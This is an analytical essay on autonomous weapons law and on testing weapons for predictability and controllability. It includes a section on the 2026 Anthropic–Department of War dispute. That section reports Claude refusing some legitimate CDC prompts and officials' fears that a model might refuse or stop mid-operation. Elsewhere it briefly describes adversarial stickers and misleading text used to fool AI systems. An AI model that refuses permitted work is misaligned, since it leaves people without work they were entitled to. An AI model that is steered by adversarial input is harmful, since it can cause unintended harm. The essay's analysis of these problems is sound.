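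The duty also matters more the longer a weapon is active. Very little can become apparent during a shell's 30 seconds in the air, but a convoy of refugees can arrive during the two hours that a loitering munition circles. Their arrival will not become apparent if nobody is watching. The ICRC therefore reads the rules as requiring attackers to keep gathering information until launch and, where feasible, during the attack, and it does not consider instructions given beforehand to be sufficient precautions by themselves. It concludes that designers should let users monitor and deactivate a weapon in time, or else give it a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism with a back-up that deactivates it.

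The parties to a conflict also have a broader and vaguer duty to take constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Georgetown Journal of International Law, 2020), Hua found little guidance on what this involves. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal called the related obligation to do everything feasible "high but not absolute". The Tallinn Manual, a restatement by legal experts of the law on cyber operations, requires commanders to be continuously sensitive to the effects of their actions and to have technical experts at hand where feasible.

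The lawyer David Akerson, whose argument Hua discusses, holds that an autonomous weapon inherently breaks this duty, because the armed force that owes the care loses the ability to exercise it. Hua replies that it is far from clear that the law requires any minimum of human control. On the text alone, Hua is right, because "constant" specifies how long people must take care but not how they must do it. A crew that restricts a munition to an empty stretch of sea has taken some care over every minute of its flight, although the crew would have to do more if it learned that a ferry was approaching.

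### Is control only a means?

Many lawyers conclude that IHL requires foreseeable and limited effects, and that control matters only because it helps achieve them. In its 2023 report, the GGE similarly stated that control "is needed to uphold compliance" with international law. The ICRC quoted this in a submission to the UN Secretary-General and added that the principle should guide the drafting of a treaty even if the treaty does not list "human control" as a requirement.

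*Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) compares seven sets of states' voluntary principles on military AI. Only three have an equivalent of the Pentagon's "governable" principle, which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Liivoja notes that some of the principles have substantial legal content, so they may help to interpret the law even though they are not binding.

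The argument explains why shells are lawful, but it makes predictability seem more fundamental than it is. Suppose a munition flies over a city, and its user cannot predict at launch which vehicle it will pick. Before each strike, it sends a clear picture to an operator, who has two minutes to decide, and it cannot strike without the operator's approval. The operator can then foresee the effects of the strike before allowing it. The law requires adequate foresight at the last moment when someone can still prevent the harm. For a shell, that moment is the firing, but a communications link and an attentive operator allow it to come later, when more is known.

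Others argue that people must keep control because only people can make the judgements that the law requires. The duties on precautions are addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Several of the judgements are also hard to reduce to a formula. The ICRC describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them for his own gain, he keeps his protection, but if he is taking them to help the enemy, he loses it for as long as he is participating in the fighting, even though a camera would record the same movements in both cases. Surrender is also hard to identify, because no single sign of it is legally agreed. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

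Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, explains more generally why following law is harder than it looks. Legal rules vary widely in kind, their words change meaning with context, and applying a rule may require reasoning about the whole situation. Heller (2023) disputes the claim that machines can never comply because they lack human understanding. People who use this claim against autonomous weapons assume that present limits are permanent. They often also assume that soldiers comply reliably, which the record of civilian deaths in war makes doubtful.

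The argument from human judgement combines two claims. The first, that machines would judge badly, is empirical. It becomes weaker as software improves, and nobody can settle it for all future weapons. The second is that the law makes people responsible for the judgement, however well a machine might do. The legal text firmly supports this claim but does not specify when the person must judge. A commander who has established that every transmitter in a stretch of desert belongs to the enemy's air defences can judge the attack before launch, but cannot do so in a city, where the facts will have changed an hour later.

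Together, the two arguments require a person to judge each attack on facts that will still hold when the weapon strikes. A user can meet this requirement by limiting the weapon to stable surroundings or by staying able to intervene, so an off-switch is not always required. If the user can do neither, the attack is unlawful.

### Weapons that learn

The dispute is sharpest over weapons that keep learning after activation. One response is to insist on human approval. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for CCW delegates, Roff and Moyes start from the premises that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. As Hua reports, they want a human legal judgement on each attack, so that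 a weapon cannot move from one attack to the next by itself. They fear that if people decide only at the level of the whole campaign or operation, they will lose almost all ability to predict the outcome.

Alan Schuller, a US Marine Corps lawyer, proposed a different test, known as reasonable predictability, at an ICRC expert meeting in March 2016 and in a law journal article the following year. Under his test, a weapon is lawfully autonomous if people can reasonably predict that it will comply with IHL. Schuller does not then require anyone to control the weapon physically at the moment of the strike, or to decide shortly before it. If people cannot reasonably predict this, in his view they have in effect delegated the decision to kill to a machine.

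Only the functions that affect compliance have to be predictable. A munition may learn new ways to save fuel, as long as this does not combine with other functions to make its attacks unpredictable. Schuller argues that a lower standard would allow people to blame computers for violations, and that a higher one would be unreasonable given the complexity of software and the confusion of battle. He advises against trying to distinguish "automated" from "autonomous" weapons, because the label has no legal consequence.

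Schuller's test covers both the shell and the loitering munition, but compliance with it is harder to observe than a hit. A tester can count how often a munition struck a launcher, but deciding whether the civilian harm was excessive requires a legal judgement. Lawyers would have to assess the trials one by one, and they might disagree. The word "reasonable" also doesn't specify how many failures are too many.

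The law professor Peter Margulies keeps a larger role for the operator. Hua summarises Margulies's standard of "dynamic diligence", which he first developed as a form of command responsibility, with the weapon as the subordinate. The weapon must be able to ask for human review in riskier settings, such as a city with civilians, and people must be able to override it at any time. They need not intervene when the weapon could do the job as well or better, or when waiting for approval would defeat the purpose of the attack. Margulies considers it an empirical question whether human input protects civilians or adds to the danger.

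That division of labour seems sensible, but it depends on the weapon detecting that a setting is risky. If its sensors misidentify a crowded market as an empty yard, it will not request human input. The override is then the only safeguard, and it works only if someone is watching. Commanders could reduce the problem by marking risky areas on a map before launch.

Hua goes furthest in the other direction, arguing that future learning weapons might comply with IHL better without prior human approval, and in some cases only if nobody can override them. Such weapons could process far more intelligence than an operator, and faster. Supervision achieves little if nobody can understand how they reach decisions, and they might find good options that people would reject. Hua's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and discovered moves that human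 players had not considered.

In Hua's main example, a weapon plans to strike target X, which will kill ten civilians. A supervisor overrides it and strikes target Y, which looks more lawful. The example works only if striking Y kills more than ten, although the article prints "less than ten", apparently by mistake. The duty of constant care would then require the armed force to keep the supervisor from overriding the weapon.

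The example assumes that the weapon is right and that someone knows it. If the system is too opaque to supervise, the only evidence that it estimates casualties better than an officer is its record in tests. As Wallach objected, that record goes out of date as the weapon learns. Go is also a poor model for war because it has fixed rules, an undisputed winner and a perfect simulation in which a program can play millions of games. Hua concedes that training a weapon for every eventuality might take "impossibly" large amounts of data.

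The example also depends on the kind of override the supervisor has. The extra deaths occur because the supervisor can redirect the attack to Y. If the supervisor could only stop the strike on X, the override would lose a military opportunity but kill no one at Y. An abort-only link would avoid the harm in Hua's example while preserving the ability to cancel an attack, for which IHL has a specific rule. A general duty of care is a weak reason to design a weapon without that ability.

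Hua accepts Schuller's standard as a minimum but proposes requiring "(feasible) optimal predictability, but at least reasonable predictability". The weapon should choose the feasible course of action with the highest probability of complying with IHL, provided that this probability is at least the level that counts as reasonable. Hua derives this from the principle of military necessity, which forbids harm beyond what is needed to weaken the enemy, and argues that the programming would take few extra resources.

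Not attacking is usually the action most certain to comply with the law. A weapon that maximised p(a) alone would never fire, so its designers would have to give some weight to military success. They would then be deciding, years before the attack, how much civilian risk a given success justifies, which the proportionality rule leaves to human judgement.

Hua's advice on testing is easier to accept. Schuller considers how a weapon interacts with the battlefield but neglects how it interacts with its operator. Operators may trust a sophisticated machine even when it is plainly malfunctioning (automation bias), or reject a good decision because it looks odd, which Hua calls reverse automation bias. Hua therefore wants weapons trained and tested with many different operators, as well as in different terrain and weather.

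The ICRC's paper leads to nearly the opposite conclusion about weapons that learn. Software that changes how a weapon selects or engages targets requires a new legal review, and a weapon that changes during an attack may be indiscriminate by nature. Schuller's middle position has the best support in the existing rules. The law does not forbid learning as such, but the user must be able to foresee that the weapon's effects will be lawful. Nobody has yet shown how to establish this for a weapon whose targeting changes after its last test.

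### How earlier treaties fixed a threshold

IHL's general rules define the threshold only as what is "reasonable" and "feasible". Treaties on particular weapons have sometimes been more exact. The closest precedents concern mines, which the ICRC describes as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

States adopted Hague Convention VIII on automatic submarine contact mines in 1907, shortly after drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War had sunk merchant and fishing boats. Article 1 forbids laying unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. This limit on how long they may stay dangerous without control applies whatever ships are nearby. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed.

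Other parts of the convention were weaker. States promised only to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. States that did not yet own mines of the required type agreed to convert their stock "as soon as possible", with no deadline.

Amended Protocol II to the CCW, from 1996, sets maximum failure rates for anti-personnel mines. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of being laid. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, for instance by letting its battery run down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If 100 of 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up must disable at least 99 of them.

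These figures apply to all anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. They also apply to anti-personnel mines laid by other means, except inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor, where an army may use mines that never switch themselves off. The protocol thus accepts either human control over the area or a proven limit on the weapon's active life. For anti-vehicle mines scattered from a distance, negotiators set no figure. These mines need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and a back-up designed to stop the mine from working once it no longer serves its military purpose.

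The percentages set how reliably a mine must switch itself off, but they do not limit whom it kills before then. A mine that meets them will still explode if a child steps on it on the tenth day. Most states soon found the protocol inadequate and agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines altogether. Applying the ban requires no measurement, because it covers any mine designed to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person.

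Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and many fail to explode on landing but can still go off when someone picks them up. Before the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008, some governments proposed exempting models with a failure rate of about 1% or less. Experience with Israel's M85 bomblet undermined the proposal. The M85 had a self-destruct device, and tests had suggested a failure rate near 1%, but researchers working with Norwegian People's Aid concluded that about 10% had failed in southern Lebanon in 2006.

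The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts munitions that have five design features. They must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions without knowing how often they fail.

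The requirement to detect a single target object is an awkward precedent for opponents of autonomous weapons. It describes sensor-fused munitions, which look for vehicles as they descend and fire at what they detect, and which the ICRC counts as autonomous weapons. States treated target detection as a safeguard because the alternative was scattering many bomblets that could not detect targets at all. They required only that the submunition be designed to detect and engage a target object, and did not specify how well its sensor must tell a tank from a bus.

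### Whether a number or a design rule would work now

The mine treaties could use numbers because whether a mine is still live after 30 days is simple to determine, and a manufacturer can test a thousand of them. Mines that stayed live were also a clear source of the harm that negotiators wanted to reduce. The M85 shows that even such a simple figure, measured on a test range, can turn out wrong in the field.

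These conditions hold for some features of autonomous weapons. A treaty could limit how many hours a munition may search, how many targets it may engage, or what share of munitions may fail to deactivate in time. Engineers can build a timer that software cannot override, and inspectors can check it. The ICRC proposes limits on duration, area and number of engagements but suggests no figures. Its demand for a back-up that deactivates a weapon which "no longer serves the military purpose" follows the 1996 protocol's wording on anti-vehicle mines, which also sets no percentage.

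The conditions do not hold for target selection. In the launcher and lorry example, the same 1% error rate led to hardly any civilian strikes in the desert and about ten in the valley. A treaty that capped the error rate would have to specify the test scenes, and an enemy could make them irrelevant by changing its camouflage. Rules that avoid measurement are better precedents, such as a ban on weapons designed to be triggered by people, or a rule that limits targets to tanks, warships and other objects that are military by nature.

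Design rules would also be harder to enforce than they were in 2008. A four-kilogram submunition weighs the same in the field as it did at the factory, but a software update can change a munition's target profile or search area overnight without changing anything an inspector could see from outside. States would need a way to show which software a weapon carries before relying on such limits.

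## Finding out how predictable a weapon is

Testers can estimate an upper limit on how often a weapon will depart from its user's forecast under conditions like those of the test. The statistical methods are simple and well established, but it is hard to ensure that conditions in war resemble the test conditions. Testers cannot show what a weapon will do on every occasion because, as the ICRC observed in 2019, they cannot try every input or even work out what share of the possible outputs they have seen.

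### From a specification to a failure rate

A munition that searches for rocket launchers may mistake a civilian lorry for one. Before testing it, someone has to write down what it should do and where, in more detail than "find launchers". A usable specification would be that it attacks only rocket launchers, inside a marked area, for at most two hours, in daylight, over farmland without snow.

The specification must also define failure. For predictability, a failure is any result outside the user's forecast, such as a strike on a lorry. Flying past a launcher may also be a failure, but testers should count it separately because designers can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

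The testers then list the conditions in which soldiers will use the munition and sample from the list, ideally at random and in realistic proportions. If they pick the test scenes by hand, they may well pick uncluttered ones. Many of the trials don't require a launch, since an aircraft can carry the munition's sensors and software over a test range, although this leaves the dive and the fuse untested.

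Suppose the munition's true failure rate is p and the testers run n independent trials. The probability that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. If none does, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For a bound of 1%, n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the testers need 299 trials without a failure. For 0.1%, they need 2,995. The bound p is approximately 3/n.

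The 95% means that a munition with a true failure rate of 1% would have only a 5% chance of getting through all 299 trials. It does not mean that the munition has a 95% chance of being good enough. Good munitions often fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, would pass only about 22% of the time. Testers can instead allow one failure in 473 trials, which supports the same 1% bound, but they must choose the rule before they start. If a manufacturer patches the software after every failed series and tries again, but the patches achieve nothing, a munition that fails 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten series.

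The number of tests needed also depends on whether a trial is one lorry or one whole mission. If the munition mistakenly attacks 1% of the lorries it detects, and detects 100 on a mission, it has a 63% chance of attacking at least one. To show that this risk is below 1% per mission, testers would need 299 complete missions without a mistaken attack, or about 30,000 lorries.

### When each environment needs its own evidence

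Suppose the army wants to use the munition in ten environments, including desert, snow and towns. The testers run 300 trials, 30 in each, and see no failures. If the army will use the munition equally often in all ten, the overall failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But a commander who fights all winter in snow learns very little from the 270 trials elsewhere, and the 30 in snow show only that the failure rate there is below 9.5%, with the same confidence.

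The total therefore grows tenfold if the testers must show the bound separately in each environment. It grows further if they want 95% confidence that all ten bounds are correct. They can get this by requiring 99.5% confidence in each.

| Failure rate to rule out | One environment | Ten environments, 95% confidence in each | Ten environments, 95% confidence in all ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
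| 1% | 299 trials | 2,990 trials | 5,280 trials |
| 0.1% | 2,995 trials | 29,950 trials | 52,960 trials |

Ten kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, and day and night make 80 combinations, and a 1% bound in each requires 23,920 clean trials in total. Testers can leave out a factor if they have good reason to think it makes no difference, but then the bound also depends on that assumption.

Repeating a test scene adds little evidence of how predictable a weapon is. If the software gives the same answer every time it sees a particular lorry from a particular angle, 300 flights over the same 30 scenes provide no more evidence than one flight over each.

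Simulation is the obvious way to run more trials, though delegations in Geneva have argued over how "realistic" it must be. A million simulated flights without a failure put a very tight bound on the failure rate in the simulator. To apply that bound to the real munition, testers have to know that the simulator reproduces whatever matters to the sensor, and they can check this only with real flights. The ICRC warns that checking a simulation's accuracy can become an endless problem, and that a simulator's design can bias both the results and any software trained in it. Simulation is more dependable for finding failures than for ruling them out. If the simulated munition attacks a lorry carrying long pipes, testers can try the real munition against a similar lorry on the range.

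### What breaks the inference

The bound applies to a particular weapon in a particular mix of conditions. Both can change after the tests.

Soldiers may use the weapon in conditions that nobody tested. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A small rounding error in the system's timekeeping grew for as long as the battery stayed switched on. The designers expected it to run for a few hours at a time, but this one had run for about 100 hours. By then the error was about a third of a second, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky for the Scud. Testers could have run thousands of three-hour trials without noticing the problem.

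Familiar conditions can also raise a weapon's failure rate if they become more common. Suppose a munition fails 0.1% of the time in clear air and 10% of the time in fog. If 5% of the trials take place in fog, its average failure rate in the trials is about 0.6%. On a coast that is foggy half the time, it would fail about 5% of the time.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay illustrates Wallach's objection that nobody can retest software that keeps learning. Microsoft released it in March 2016, and it went on learning from the people who talked to it. They soon had it expressing extremist views, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. After an ordinary update, how much of the old evidence still applies depends on what changed. Engineers who change only the battery gauge may be able to show that targeting works exactly as before and keep the earlier evidence. If they retrain the image recogniser, they may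 fix one mistake and introduce another somewhere unrelated, so they should restart the count of clean trials from zero.

Several systems together can behave in a way that none of them does alone. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other at about 1.27 times. Each rule was predictable, but every round of adjustments raised both prices by about 27%, and the price of one copy reached $23.7 million before anyone stepped in. A swarm of 50 munitions has 1,225 pairs that might affect each other, as well as larger groups. To bound a swarm's failure rate, testers must count each flight of the whole swarm as one trial.

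Random sampling is misleading when an enemy can search for failures. The ICRC cites research in which small stickers on a stop sign led an image recogniser of the kind used in self-driving cars to read it as a speed-limit sign. Suppose only one pattern in a million fools a munition. Testers who show it 299 random patterns have about a 0.03% chance of finding that pattern. An enemy who finds it can paint it on every vehicle, and the failure rate against those vehicles rises from one in a million to 100%. It is well worth hiring experts to look for such patterns, but if they find nothing, this shows only that they failed with the time and methods they had.

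Finally, some conditions are too rare for the sample to include. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. If a dangerous condition occurs on one flight in 10,000, a series of 299 flights has only a 3% chance of including it. Testers would need about 30,000 flights for a 95% chance of seeing it. Staging dangerous conditions deliberately works better, but testers can stage only those that someone has imagined.

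### Machine vision and language models

These problems affect older weapons too, but they are worse for weapons that use machine learning. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the main difficulty as brittleness, a rapid loss of performance outside the conditions of the training data. Even a change that a person would consider irrelevant may cause this loss. For example, a model trained to recognise lorries in forest images may not recognise a lorry in a desert. Such failures can also be hard to detect, because the model gives no sign that its output is unreliable.

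Their most useful point for testers is that a weapon trained on varied data can still end up fitted to the conditions in which it is tested. They imagine a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but validated only in temperate Europe. With each round of adjustment and testing, it fits European conditions better and may get worse elsewhere. Suppose its error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% on European farmland but rises from 2% to 6% in jungle. The test reports would show steady improvement, and a buyer who knew that the training data included jungle could reasonably feel reassured. Testers can guard against this by keeping some test scenes secret from the engineers, drawing them from every environment of intended use, and using them only once.

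This is a position paper, and its examples are scenarios rather than measurements. The mechanism is plausible and well known from civilian AI, but a reviewer cannot measure how brittle a particular weapon is without testing it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also contrast modern AI weapons with the Harpy, whose simple tracking they consider predictable. That fairly describes how the Harpy works, but its user still does not know which radar it will strike.

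An object-recognition system's confidence score is a poor substitute for testing. The ICRC asks what it means for the predictability of a self-driving car that its software labels something "94% pedestrian". The score means little until testers have checked many objects that received it and found that about 94% were pedestrians. Even then, the score may be wrong in fog or in another country.

Language models, which generate text and can operate other software, are harder still to test for use in a weapon, because they accept almost any input. An engineer can list the terrain and weather in which a radar seeker will operate, but not every intelligence report, message from another unit or enemy broadcast that a language model might read. The enemy may also write text to mislead the model.

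### Anthropic and the Department of War

A public dispute in early 2026 raised the question of what people mean when they call such models reliable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told the company to permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

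Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026) that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He left open the future use of such weapons and thought they might prove critical to national defence. But he argued that without proper oversight they could not exercise the judgement of professional troops, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. He said the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on improving reliability.

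Anthropic's claim carries some weight, because companies seldom tell a large customer that their product is not good enough, and Anthropic knew its models' weaknesses better than most outsiders. But the statement includes no failure rate, test conditions or level at which a model would become reliable enough, so nobody could check it by the procedure above. It also applies only to the models of February 2026, and later ones need their own tests.

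The department's officials were not entirely consistent about what they wanted. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wanted to keep that option. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he describes plans to allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. His example is a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond. He thinks an autonomous defence would be low-risk because it would operate in space against an attacking missile.

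Michael is right that such a setting is simpler than a town, since an interceptor in space is unlikely to encounter civilians, but it is hard to sample. Testers can fire at practice targets and run simulations, but they have no data from real Chinese attacks, and an enemy would choose its decoys to fool the defence.

Amodei feared that the model would act wrongly, whereas Michael's worry about reliability was that it would not act at all. Michael told Fortune (2026) that he had feared an outage or a refusal in the middle of a future fight, and Defense One (2026) reports a similar scenario, in which a company's safeguards suddenly stop an AI agent that the military is using. Testers learn little about one failure by testing for the other. A model that refused every request would never strike a civilian, while one without safeguards might never refuse an order and still choose targets badly.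 Testers would have to report both failure rates, and buyers would have to decide how many refusals to accept for each mistaken strike avoided.

Refusals were a problem in at least one government agency. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest malice or negligence, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. This is another case of a system used in conditions its designers did not have in mind, because the safeguards were meant for the general public and the agency's requests were unusual but legitimate.

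Michael also warned in a memo of 2 March that the model could "drift", that the department would be operating a "black box", and that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation. The court found very little in the government's record to support these warnings. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access it, change it or shut it down. A new version is a separately trained model that replaces the old one. Cloud providers and the department test each new version before use, partly by giving it prompts that mimic real tasks and comparing its behaviour with that of earlier models and people. The record contained no explanation of why such tests would miss drift or hidden biases.

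These findings address the concern that the software might change after testing. They do not rule out the other kind of drift engineers describe, in which the world changes while the model stays the same. A frozen recogniser trained on bare tanks may fail once crews start covering them with sheet metal and cages, and the old test results would then no longer reflect how well it works.

The demand for "all lawful uses" was awkward for testers. Michael complained that Anthropic kept offering exceptions for particular scenarios, and that he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. That is a sensible reason to want a broad contract, but testing starts from a specification, and nobody can draw a representative sample from every lawful use of a language model over two decades. The department would have to specify and test each use separately, whatever the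 contract permitted.

The courts did not settle whether Claude was reliable enough for weapons. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. On 27 August the California court struck down one designation, mainly as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

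At the hearing in May, two of the judges had suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools helped justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic had made much the same point in arguing for keeping its models out of autonomous weapons. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

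### Whether good test results make explanations unnecessary

If the black box passes its tests, people may not need to know how it works. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that the soldiers who use a weapon generally do not. He starts from Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps unknown tunnels. Nobody can say what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels, but the same is true of a soldier sent to map them. Wood thinks it is better to ask whether people can predict what the drone will do *given* a certain input. This is close to technical predictability, and trials can measure it.

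Wood gives several reasons for doubting that explanations help in battle. Nobody can read them if the weapon is out of contact. A list drawn up beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light, and would be too long to use. If an operator is watching, a poor explanation can mislead them. Wood cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's example of heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that influenced an image recogniser. The map explaining why an animal might be a Siberian husky looked almost the same as the one explaining why it might be a transverse flute. A fuller explanation might avoid this, but an operator in combat has no time to study it. Wood also fears that commanders will treat "explainable" as a formality and hand the system to people who barely know it.

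Wood would rather have handlers who know a system the way a dog handler knows an assault dog. The handler cannot read the dog's mind but learns, over months of training together, when it will obey and when it is likely to misbehave. A psychologist who can explain dogs in general would probably predict that particular dog less well. As an example of what goes wrong without good teamwork, Wood cites Iran Air Flight 655. The US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board, after the ship's crew mistook it for a fighter. Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and failures of cooperation between units, and an explanation of the software would have fixed none of these.

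The ICRC and the US Department of Defense both say that responsible use requires explainability. The ICRC's strongest argument, which concerns testing more than combat, is that systems that do not explain their outputs are harder to test and verify. Wood reports that Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo go further, arguing that machine learning makes such weapons inherently unpredictable as well as opaque. Wood replies that their definition of an autonomous weapon is very strict, and that their objection is aimed at systems that learn during use, which he leaves out of his argument.

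Wood is persuasive about the operator's screen, but his case depends on the handler having seen the system in conditions like those of the battle. Explanations can help testers identify those conditions. For example, the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow might pass 299 trials on ordinary photographs. A tester who learns from an explanation that it relies on the background will try huskies in snow, and may find the fault quickly. Explanations do not reduce the number of failure-free trials needed to bound the failure rate, but they can show testers which conditions to try next. Wood would probably accept this use of them.

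The comparison with dogs also has limits. A handler works with the same dog for years, but a munition flies only once. Soldiers can still learn from practice rounds because every copy runs the same software, which in that respect makes munitions easier to get to know than dogs. But a software update can suddenly make that experience out of date.

### What a tester can certify

Identical copies of a weapon also fail together. Suppose an army fires 100 munitions, each with a 1% failure rate. If they fail independently, the chance of six or more failures is roughly 1 in 2,000. Suppose instead that the munitions work perfectly except on one day in 100, when the light causes all of them to mistake lorries for launchers. The average failure rate is still 1%, but the commander faces a 1% chance that all 100 will fail. Testers who fly every trial on the same few days could easily miss this, so they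 should spread trials over many days and report failures by day as well as in total.

In war, it is often hard to tell when a weapon has done something its user did not expect. When a drone hits a propane tank at a petrol station, as in Zaporizhzhia, analysts may be able to learn from the wreckage what its software could recognise, but not whether the operator expected it to hit the tank. Armies could learn much more from combat if users recorded, before each launch, what they expected the weapon to strike and where. Analysts could then count the strikes that differed from those expectations, though they would miss some because it may be impossible to inspect the target afterwards.

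A tester can certify, with a stated level of confidence, that a given version of the software fails no more often than a stated rate in listed conditions. The certificate should also list the conditions that nobody tested. Testing physical limits, such as how far the munition can fly on its battery, takes far fewer trials because these limits do not depend on the software.

No tester can certify what will be in the target area when the weapon is used, or what the enemy will try next. The commander has to judge whether the conditions match those on the certificate, and can do so only if the certificate describes them in terms that a soldier can check. "No snow on the ground" is a more useful condition than "within the distribution of the training data", because a soldier cannot tell by looking at a valley whether the second is true.

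## Finding out how controllable a weapon is

A commander can learn from a test certificate how a weapon behaved in certain conditions. To find out how controllable the weapon is, testers also have to study the crew, the radio link and the place of use, because a stop button is of little use if the operator is looking at another screen.

Boulanin and colleagues divide control into limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings and human supervision. They drew on existing research and a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where experts worked through fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. The study is a good guide to what to check, but it does not measure how well these controls work.

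### Limits on the weapon

Designers and users can restrict what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and with how much explosive. They can also add a fail-safe that makes it stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its area. These limits still work when nobody is supervising the weapon and its communications are jammed. They limit the harm a mistake can do but do not prevent the mistake, so a munition confined to four square kilometres for two hours can still strike the wrong vehicle in that area.

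The drawbacks of a time limit are mostly military. An enemy who learns that the munition stops searching after two hours can hide its launchers for that long. A munition that destroys itself is an expensive loss, and its falling debris can cause harm.

Engineers can check a timer on a bench by running it hot, cold, on a failing battery and after a software crash. An area limit is harder to check because the weapon has to determine its position, and an enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation signals. Testers should feed the weapon false positions and see whether it stays inside the boundary. A limit on target types is only as reliable as the software that recognises them, so it needs the same trials as any other claim about predictability.

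### Limits on the surroundings

A navy can declare an exclusion zone, and an army can put up fences and warnings or use the weapon where nobody lives. If the area contains only enemy radars, even a weapon that is mediocre at recognising targets will do little unintended harm.

Soldiers have to enforce such a zone, the warnings tell the enemy roughly where the weapon is, and fishermen or farmers can't use the area. In a city, an army can rarely keep civilians out. Boulanin and colleagues point out that armies used signs and fences around landmines for decades, but these did too little to protect civilians.

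Testers can check whether the crew notices intruders by sending boats or vehicles into the zone without telling the crew, then recording how many it detects and how quickly. They should also repeat the survey of the area shortly before any real use, because a valley that was empty during an exercise may fill with refugees once fighting starts.

### Supervision

Of the three kinds of control, only supervision lets people respond after launch to something nobody foresaw. It also demands the most, because it needs an alert crew and a radio link that the enemy may jam or trace. According to the ICRC, a supervisor needs to know what is happening, have enough time to act, and be able to take over the weapon or switch it off.

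Boulanin and colleagues describe people as bad supervisors by default, because their attention wanders. People may also trust a machine too much, or too little after a run of false alarms. They may be "out of the loop", unable to understand what is happening when they suddenly have to intervene. The same problem occurs in aviation. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 handed control back to the pilots, who did not understand the situation in time, and the aircraft crashed.

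The study recommends user trials before an army accepts a weapon, to find out whether the planned supervision works in practice. It also recommends continual training and giving supervisors something active to do. These measures are sensible, but they all take staff time, and one reason to buy autonomous weapons is to need fewer people.

### Twenty seconds to stop an attack

Whether a supervisor has enough time is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a gun protecting a ship is in automatic mode when an object appears on its radar 6 km away, closing at 300 m/s. The object will arrive in

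6,000 m ÷ 300 m/s = 20 seconds.

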